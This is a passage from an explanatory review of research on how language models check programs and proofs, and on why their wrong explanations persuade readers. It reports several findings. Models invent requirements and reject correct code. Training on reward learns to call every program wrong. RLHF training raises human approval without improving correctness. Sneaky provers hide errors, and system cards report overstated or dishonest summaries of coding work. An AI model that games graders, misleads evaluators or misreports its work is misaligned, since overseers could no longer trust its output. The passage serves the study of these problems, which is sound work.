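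The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which recursively breaks the product into many small multiplications. It then skips every multiplication that isn't needed to compute a wanted entry. The proof shows that this skips enough multiplications to bring the total below N² by a small power of D.

Each condition has a job in this proof:

- **Few entries are wanted.** The proof uses this limit to count the multiplications that remain. If all N² entries were wanted, writing them down would already take N² steps, and the claim would be false.
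- **The matrices are thin.** In the simplest version, N is at least D¹⁸. Many multiplications can share the additions that prepare their inputs, and this condition keeps the cost of those additions negligible.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also state that the method gives no speed-up once D exceeds about N^0.12, and that a related problem with three groups of similar size remains open.

So the argument changes with its conditions, as the coin proof does. Claude also did the opposite of what Huang and colleagues saw in their memorisation errors. It changed a known technique for computing every entry to take advantage of needing only some of them. The change was not routine, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed.

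The assignment resembled a *BrokenMath* question. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that assume the Zero-k-Clique problem is hard. Claude found a faster algorithm for the problem instead of building on that assumption.

The result shows that a model can produce an argument that depends on its conditions in the right way, but not how often models do this. The employee was investigating several open problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not report how many attempts failed. The successful session also produced 16 million tokens, almost 500 times the limit that Sayeedi and colleagues set for each answer. The published proof is the two authors' own presentation, so it is better evidence of Claude's ability to find a method than of its ability to explain one.

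## Whether models can find the flaw in a wrong solution or proof

A model that drops a condition while solving a problem might still notice the omission if asked to review its program and proof, or a second model might notice it. Checking can mean judging whether a solution is right, locating the false step, producing a counterexample or repairing the solution, and a model can succeed at one of these tasks while failing at another.

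### Four checking tasks

Suppose a version of the shortest-stretch problem, with target s, allows negative numbers, but a model still submits the two-pointer program and its proof.

| Task | A correct answer | A way to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the solution | It is wrong | Call every solution wrong |
| Locate the false step | Removing numbers from the window can raise its sum | Name a common type of mistake |
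| Produce a counterexample | [1, -2, 3] with s = 3 | Try small arrays at random |
| Repair the solution | Use a queue of running totals | Ignore the program and write a new one |

A valid counterexample proves the program wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Failing to find one doesn't prove the program right. A false step in the proof doesn't prove the program wrong, as DeepSeek V3's incomplete editorial for a correct AtCoder program shows. A checker who finds the false step may still not know a method that works for negative numbers.

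Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee being able to find the flaw in a wrong solution or proof. A solver needs only one method that works, but breaking another person's program requires working out what an unfamiliar method does and which inputs make it fail.

### Early models and "counterfeit" programs

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied wrong programs written by language models that passed a weak check. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, such a "counterfeit" had to pass at least 10% of the tests. The researchers mixed correct programs and counterfeits in equal numbers, so guessing would be right half the time. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly and did much worse on the counterfeits than on the correct programs. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly and had no such bias.

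In one task, a function must check that every opening bracket in a string has a corresponding closing bracket. GPT-3.5 approved a program that only counts both kinds and compares the totals. That program accepts "><", where the closing bracket comes first. But when GPT-3.5 wrote the function itself, it correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one.

The models also had to predict a program's output without seeing the task it was written for. On inputs where a counterfeit program fails, the models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the output a correct program would give. They seem to have read the code as the correct program it resembled.

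In the repair task, the models were told only that the program was wrong, and they usually succeeded less often than if they had started from scratch. Even in the most favourable setting, repair did better than a fresh attempt on only 35 of 81 problems. How easily a model solved a problem was also a poor predictor of how well it judged programs for that problem.

### Solving a problem and refuting a wrong solution

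Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a benchmark called REFUTE, in which a model must break a program that is known to be wrong. It contains 324 wrong submissions, one per problem, from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. The researchers left out problems rated below 1200 and ranked each remaining problem's wrong submissions by the score

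10,000h + t + 10b

where h is 1 if another programmer hacked the submission after it had passed all the authors' tests, t is the number of tests it passed before failing, and b is 1 if its author has a rating of at least 2000. A hacked submission therefore always ranks first.

To remove wrong programs that fail on almost any input, Sinha and colleagues had a Gemini model write a random test generator from the problem statement alone, and dropped the 58 programs that failed on its inputs within a minute. They dropped another 21 because the contestants had planted a bug as bait for hackers.

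The model sees the problem and the wrong program, and writes code that prints an input. A script checks that this input meets the constraints. The benchmark then runs the wrong program and a correct one on it and compares their outputs. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Problems solved (estimated) | Programs refuted | Programs refuted when shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
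| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Running code helped only R1 noticeably, raising its rate to 8.6%.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder than solving the problem. The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the difference. The solving rates were estimated from the models' contest ratings, not measured on these problems. The researchers also chose wrong programs that were hard to break, but did not choose problems that were equally hard to solve. Ordinary wrong submissions would probably give a smaller gap. The last column is better evidence. Giving o3-mini a correct solution made almost no difference to its results, so its main difficulty can't have been not knowing the right method.

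The refutation rates are out of date. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested newer models on 1,046 submissions to a site called the Universal Online Judge. All of these had passed the site's standard tests before another user broke them. Each model gave a verdict and, if it suspected a fault, code to generate a counterexample. The models in this table could not run any code themselves:

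| Model | Called the program wrong (%) | Produced a valid counterexample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.5 | 38.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7 | 67.1 |

R1 and o3-mini had succeeded on about 4% of the hacked submissions in REFUTE, which are similar. Much of the progress probably comes from better reasoning. *CodeHacker* (2026) also reports that reasoning models are substantially better than non-reasoning models at breaking wrong programs.

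The verdicts alone don't show most of the difference between these models. Qwen3.6 called the most programs wrong but made the fewest fail. Every program in this set is wrong, so a model can score well by calling everything wrong. Deng and colleagues also built a set in which a third of the programs are correct. On the harder problems in that set, Qwen3.6's verdicts were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every program wrong.

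Training can teach a model the same shortcut. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, on training data in which 85% of the programs were wrong. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also almost stopped testing programs, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to fewer than one. For wrong programs, the researchers then gave 0.05 of a possible 1.00 for the correct verdict and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. After training with this reward, their model Arbiter, which can run code, broke 62.7% of wrong programs, up from 40.6% before training.

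Three competitive programmers read 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses, so the four tasks can be compared on the same programs. Arbiter's counterexample worked 71.6% of the time when its diagnosis was correct and 10.3% of the time when the diagnosis was wrong or empty. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a real bug, 82.2% included the bug's cause and 54.0% included a suggested fix.

Knowing why a program fails seems to help a model repair it more than having an input on which it fails. GPT-OSS-120B revised programs for the 12 hardest problems in one experiment, starting from an average of 12.8 points out of 100. Its best scores within eight submissions averaged 39.1 points with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis, and 35.8 with the verdict and the code that generates the counterexample.

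### Faults found in correct programs

A checker can also reject correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide whether each program met its requirement without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest prompt also asked the model to explain a "no" and fix the code. The table shows how the error rates on HumanEval changed from the short prompt to the full one:

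| Model | Correct programs rejected (%) | Buggy programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.1 |

On MBPP, a set of simpler Python tasks, GPT-4o's rate of wrong rejections rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. A third prompt, which asked for an explanation but no fix, had a less uniform effect. GPT-4o rejected 58.5% of the correct HumanEval programs under this prompt, while Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer than they did with the yes-or-no prompt.

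Jin and Chen contrast this with the common assumption that explaining a decision improves it. But their prompts ask for the verdict first, so the written explanation comes too late to affect it. The full prompt also asks for extra work only after a "no", which may suggest to the model that there is something to fix. The experiment shows that the wording of a request can shift the verdict, but not that a model judges worse if it reasons before answering.

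The models gave 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48.2%), they claimed an error in the logic, often without a counterexample. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement that the task doesn't contain. Some rejections may be defensible, because MBPP task descriptions are about one line long and a program can fit one reading but not another.

When a model proposed a fix for a program it had rejected, running the fix often showed that the rejection was mistaken. Jin and Chen compared the original program with the model's repaired version and overturned the verdict if the repair changed nothing or made things worse. In a new set of runs, this cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%.

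A model can also correctly reject a program but give the wrong reason. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation matched the recorded symptom 98.2% of the time but the recorded type of bug only 59.1% of the time. The symptom is often just "incorrect output", which is easy to name.

These labels are rough. One buggy program counts the digits of a number with a loop that should stop at 0 but stops at 12. A model's explanation correctly identifies this stopping condition, but the evaluation marks the cause as wrong because the model describes it as missing logic and the label is a misused value. The evaluation marks the symptom as right, though the model claims the program returns a wrong result for 11223305. If each pass removes the last digit, that number never becomes 12, so the loop runs forever and the program returns no result.

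### Grades for written arguments

Researchers can't test a prose proof by running it, so they compare models' grades with those of experts. Hadhoud and colleagues did this for the 22 editorials that an olympiad medallist had graded. Gemini 3 Pro, given the official editorials, agreed with the medallist on whether the method was correct in 18 of the 22 cases (82%). A grader that called every method correct would have agreed in 15.

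Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The medallist accepted 15 editorials and rejected 7, so both figures are possible only if Gemini rejected three editorials that the medallist accepted and accepted one that the medallist rejected. Gemini agreed with the medallist on the reason for five of the seven incorrect editorials, but on the severity of the error for only three. Both graded only the method, so the result doesn't show that Gemini would notice a gap in a proof.

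*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tests proofs directly and on a larger scale. Thirteen experienced judges graded 5,062 proofs that models had written for mathematics competition problems. The researchers then tested models as graders on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human grade 89.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

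Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded, so GPT-5 was close to human level on this measure. The 90.4% measures the judges' agreement rather than their accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, each judge errs about 5% of the time.

Harder proofs expose larger weaknesses. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 proofs by models, at undergraduate and doctoral level, and had experts mark every error. A model had to judge each proof and explain its verdict, and another model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. The last column gives the share of a separate set of undergraduate problems that each model could prove itself. All figures are percentages:

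| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

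A model that is good at proving theorems or breaking programs isn't necessarily good at rejecting false proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 could prove almost three times as many problems as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models rejected invalid proofs at about the same rate. In the study by Deng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of the hacked programs.

The models here mostly erred by accepting too much, while those in the code-review study rejected too much. The tasks and prompts differ, so neither result establishes a general bias. Kong and colleagues also selected proofs on which an automatic checker had given conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. Obvious errors are rare in such a set, so models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

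Polish is little help in judging whether a proof is correct. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, report that when models fail to solve a problem, they often write "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs". What counts as a flaw can also depend on the grading standard. *QEDBENCH* (2026) has models grade university-level proofs against two sets of criteria, one based on the course's textbook definitions and one that permits steps a specialist would find trivial. An unstated condition could count as a gap only under the first.

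A model can also give different verdicts on the same proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four smaller open models with two frontier models when grading competition proofs. The smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate and up to about 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again. The prompt affected the accuracy of all six models.

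One response is to grade each proof several times and accept it only if it passes every time, as Kong and colleagues do with eight gradings. However, this also rejects more valid proofs. If a grader accepts a valid proof 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the proof will pass all eight gradings only 66% of the time.

A reference solution may help models grade proofs only slightly. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0% when it was given one, while o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, with reference solutions, the best cheap open models did statistically no worse at pass-or-fail grading than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

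Models may have particular trouble judging their own work. Gu and colleagues found no sign of this in 2024, but Dekoninck and colleagues found it in three of the four models they compared. For example, o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the proofs by each of the other models. These figures don't show whether o3 accepted its own flawed proofs or rejected its own valid ones. Dekoninck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence that language models often favour their own output.

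### Signs of error inside the model

Models rarely report failure unprompted. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 wrong solutions, and only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3. A model might still detect that something is wrong without writing it down.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for an internal sign of correctness in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, recorded its internal activity after each, and subtracted one record from the other. Across many such pairs, they found the main direction in which the differences varied. They then scored new programs by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

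The researchers then used the scores to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks, random choice would be right 27.5% of the time. The internal score was right 50.3% to 56.3% of the time, depending on the model. The model's stated confidence was right 24.7% to 41.1% of the time, using the better of two ways of asking for each model. Choosing the program the model was most likely to write was right only about 5% of the time.

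The internal score behind that last figure may partly distinguish reference solutions from typical model output, because the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and language models had written all three wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues checked this by extracting the direction from tasks for which a single model had written both the correct and the incorrect programs. On BigCodeBench, the resulting scores were right between 12.2% and 33.0% of the time, and two of the four models did worse than chance. But this check used only five tasks at a time to find the direction, and the scores were more accurate for some models on HumanEval.

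Authorship can't explain all of the results. Another experiment used the scores to rank several programs generated for the same task. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method solved 51.1% more tasks than a single attempt, compared with 32.5% more for picking one of the programs at random. On HumanEval, the gain was 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for the best competing method.

A score of this kind only compares candidates, so one of them comes first even if all are wrong. The researchers also needed programs already labelled right or wrong to find the direction. Even a reliable score would therefore not amount to an internal judgement of whether a program is correct.

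## Why wrong explanations persuade, and how readers respond

Readers may miss the flaw in a fluent proof, as model graders often do, and training can make the flaw harder to see. Much of a model's training adjusts it to give more of the answers that score well. This does nothing to remove false explanations that score as well as true ones, and it makes false explanations more common if they score better.

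### What the scores leave out

Suppose again that the shortest-stretch problem allows negative numbers. A model submits the two-pointer program and explains that a longer window always has a larger sum.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A hurried rater might well approve the two-pointer answer, because the program is familiar and the explanation is true for positive numbers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

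Automatic tests would reject the program if they included an array such as [1, -2, 3] with a target of 3. But tests run only the program, so a correct program gets the same score with a valid proof, a false proof or no proof.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't by itself favour persuasive explanations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, answered each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

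When nobody scores a model's text, it can become unreadable instead of convincing. So the polish of a false proof probably comes from sources such as human ratings or the many editorials and textbook proofs that models learn from.

### The expected score of a guess

Scoring can also encourage a model to submit a program that it has low confidence in. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

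Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to a greedy algorithm being right, and a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one or "I don't know". Over ten such problems, the model's expected score is 3 points if it always submits the greedy program and 0 if it always answers "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

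Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.) The 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it should answer.

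Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models change real software and the changes are graded by running tests.

This argument explains why a model might submit a doubtful program, but not why it would leave out its doubts. A program passes the same tests whether the model describes it as correct or writes "I am 30% sure". DeepSeek R1's closing text on the smallest-array problem omitted the doubts in its trace, but keeping them would not have changed its test scores. Human raters' preference for assertive answers could explain the change in tone, though nobody has shown that it caused the change in R1.

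The argument is also about incentives, and models under similar incentives behave differently. Of the models Dekoninck and colleagues tested, o3 produced nearly all the admissions of failure.

### Programs that survive a reader's tests

Wen and colleagues ran the key early experiment on whether training can raise approval without raising correctness. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code model, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning.

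The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' later judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those judgments.

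Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training, on a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. They earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues also ran two versions of a reading task, in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The 35 evaluators for this task had three minutes per question. The table gives percentages before and after training, except for approval, which is the change in percentage points:

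| | Change in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more errors.

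Wrong programs were harder to check after the training. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students relied more on tests. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed a student's first test, but afterward some passed all three to five tests. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one only 26.8%, but only the later one passed every test the evaluator wrote.

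This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about its readers. The reward removes programs that fail on simple inputs, so the wrong programs that remain fail mostly on complicated ones, and students who test only simple inputs will miss the faults. The two-pointer program would do well under such a reward because it gives the right answer on small arrays of positive numbers.

The students saw programs with no written argument, so the programming result is about code that looks right. The reading task is closer to a false proof, because the trained models made up statistics and quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers than they had before training.

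### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

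Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward, but with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The reward had risen while accuracy fell when they reran the original set-up, but this did not happen with the newer model and short passages. The short passages therefore explain the lack of learning better than they explain why the reward rose while accuracy fell.

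The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the programs became less readable. The limit doesn't obviously explain the wrong programs that passed the students' tests, since training rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat either human study, so the approval figures for programs still stand, though they come from an unusual training set-up. Wen and colleagues told them that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation.

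Both groups accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general claim with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, the responses also contained more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). R1's remark that sorted order is "lex smallest" resembles paltering because it is true but doesn't support the program, although nothing in R1's text shows an intention to mislead.

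### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Readers tend to trust an answer more when its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, based on its explanation. The questions were academic multiple-choice and short trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

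The researchers measured how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. People who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

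A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, a difference small enough to be noise.

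Wording also had a strong effect, and it can help readers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, readers were better at judging the answers. Doing the same for programs would require a reliable estimate of whether the program is right, and small models' stated confidence was a poor guide to that in tests by Ribeiro and colleagues.

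The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the model's answers, and their final answers on the multiple-choice questions matched the model's 82% of the time. A programmer with a problem statement and a computer is better able to check an answer.

### Programmers and comments that omit a condition

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested people with that advantage but did not ask them to judge full proofs. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a short function with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The assertion was a postcondition, the Q in Hoare's triple, written as a line of code that raises an error if the function's result is wrong. The programmers could assume the function worked properly and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

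Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when they judged correctly. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

The programmers accepted about 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so their acceptance is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 10% of a model's assertions are wrong, about 7% of the accepted ones will still be wrong.

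The largest difference was for a function that returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without repeats. This is the incorrect assertion:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts repeats in the result, although it looks like a check for repeats in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1], so it raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion called it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. These percentages are based on few people, since each assertion received about 14 judgments on average.

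Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Even accurate comments brought no significant improvement, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help. The comments most relevant to false proofs are those that leave out a condition in the assertion. For the correct assertion about common elements, such a comment described the result as sorted but omitted that it has no repeats.

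Programmers who saw comments with an omission were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment. They were also more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 against 3.99. The evidence that confidence rose is fairly strong, but the evidence that accuracy fell is weaker. The comparison with no comment uses only raw percentages, and the difference from accurate comments (p = 0.037) is one of several that the researchers tested without adjusting for the number of tests.

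Kaufman and colleagues then had ten more programmers think aloud as they judged five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it failed (18 of 29 cases). In 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. If a fluent explanation arouses no suspicion, readers may therefore never look for the counterexample that would expose the error. In the main experiment, programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took an average of 97 seconds, while those who caught the error took 123.

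Comparing the conditions one by one worked better than relying on intuition. Judgments that involved intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. One programmer checked an assertion against the function's requirements and noticed that it was "entirely missing the integer criterion." A reader who applies the unused-premise rule to a correctness proof makes the same kind of comparison.

### Wrong suggestions with and without reasons

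A wrong answer can mislead people even without an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision significantly more often than people who worked without it. When the suggestion was only a label, tutors were wrong on 66.0% of these questions and the public on 75.5%. When it came with written reasoning alone, the difference between tutors and the public was no longer significant. This could mean that the reasoning weakens the advantage of expertise, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that.

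More explanation doesn't always produce more agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers accepted or rejected a code change under three levels of explanation. They followed the AI's recommendation most often when the explanation was moderate, and their reported trust did not correlate with whether they followed it. The study did not include wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the engineers would have caught one.

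Critiques can help readers find errors even when explanations defending an answer do not. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they read critiques by models trained to write them. A critique of a correctness proof might point out that the argument never uses positivity, which a reader can check in seconds. But models can also invent faults, as they did when they rejected correct programs in Jin and Chen's tests.

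### Training models to write solutions that readers can check

Kirchner and colleagues looked for a way to keep solutions readable while still rewarding correct answers. They trained a "prover", which writes solutions, against a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether a solution is correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns from solutions whose final answers the researchers can check, and is trained to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
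2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from relying on style. If the verifier accepts solutions because they are confident and well organised, it will accept many false ones, and its next round of training will correct this.

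After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. The model trained only for correct answers was still more accurate, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

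The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler with each round of training, and contractors appeared to catch fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues say that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The same training can produce clear solutions that are either correct or false, depending on the role the model is given.

In these experiments, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the helpful prover can earn its full reward for a right answer reached through a false step. DeepSeek V3's editorial for the AtCoder problem is similar, since its program is correct but its argument is missing a premise. Rewarding valid arguments would require labels for the arguments themselves, which are much more expensive than answers to grade-school problems.

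*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model learns only to solve problems, and a second, the "translator", rewrites its solutions in a form that is easier to check. This could help a reader check whether a program is correct. The reader would learn less about how well the first model understands the problem, because a different model writes the explanation after the solution exists.

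### Overstated results in coding work

Developers have started to measure a related fault, how often models give false accounts of their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed the card for software developers, reports the card's rates of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released four months earlier.

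That is a 14-fold reduction, which is evidence against the idea that training inevitably makes models overstate their results. But an honest summary can still contain a false proof, because a model that calls a greedy algorithm optimal may be reporting its best judgment and still be wrong. This differs from reporting tests it never ran, which is a false account of its actions that a developer can check against a log.

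Low rates in a test also don't rule out the fault in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same card, describes Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Monitoring still found rare cases where it overstated what a user had authorised.

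## What tests and machine-checked proofs can settle

A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, however good its explanation sounds. Tests can find one only among the inputs someone tried. A machine-checked proof can show that the program is right, but it covers only the claim someone wrote down.

### Stress testing against a slow program

A stress test runs the fast program in doubt and a slower program for the same problem on many small inputs. The slower program tries every possibility, which makes it impractical for full-size inputs but simple enough to trust. If their answers differ on an input and the slower program is right, that input is a counterexample to the fast program.

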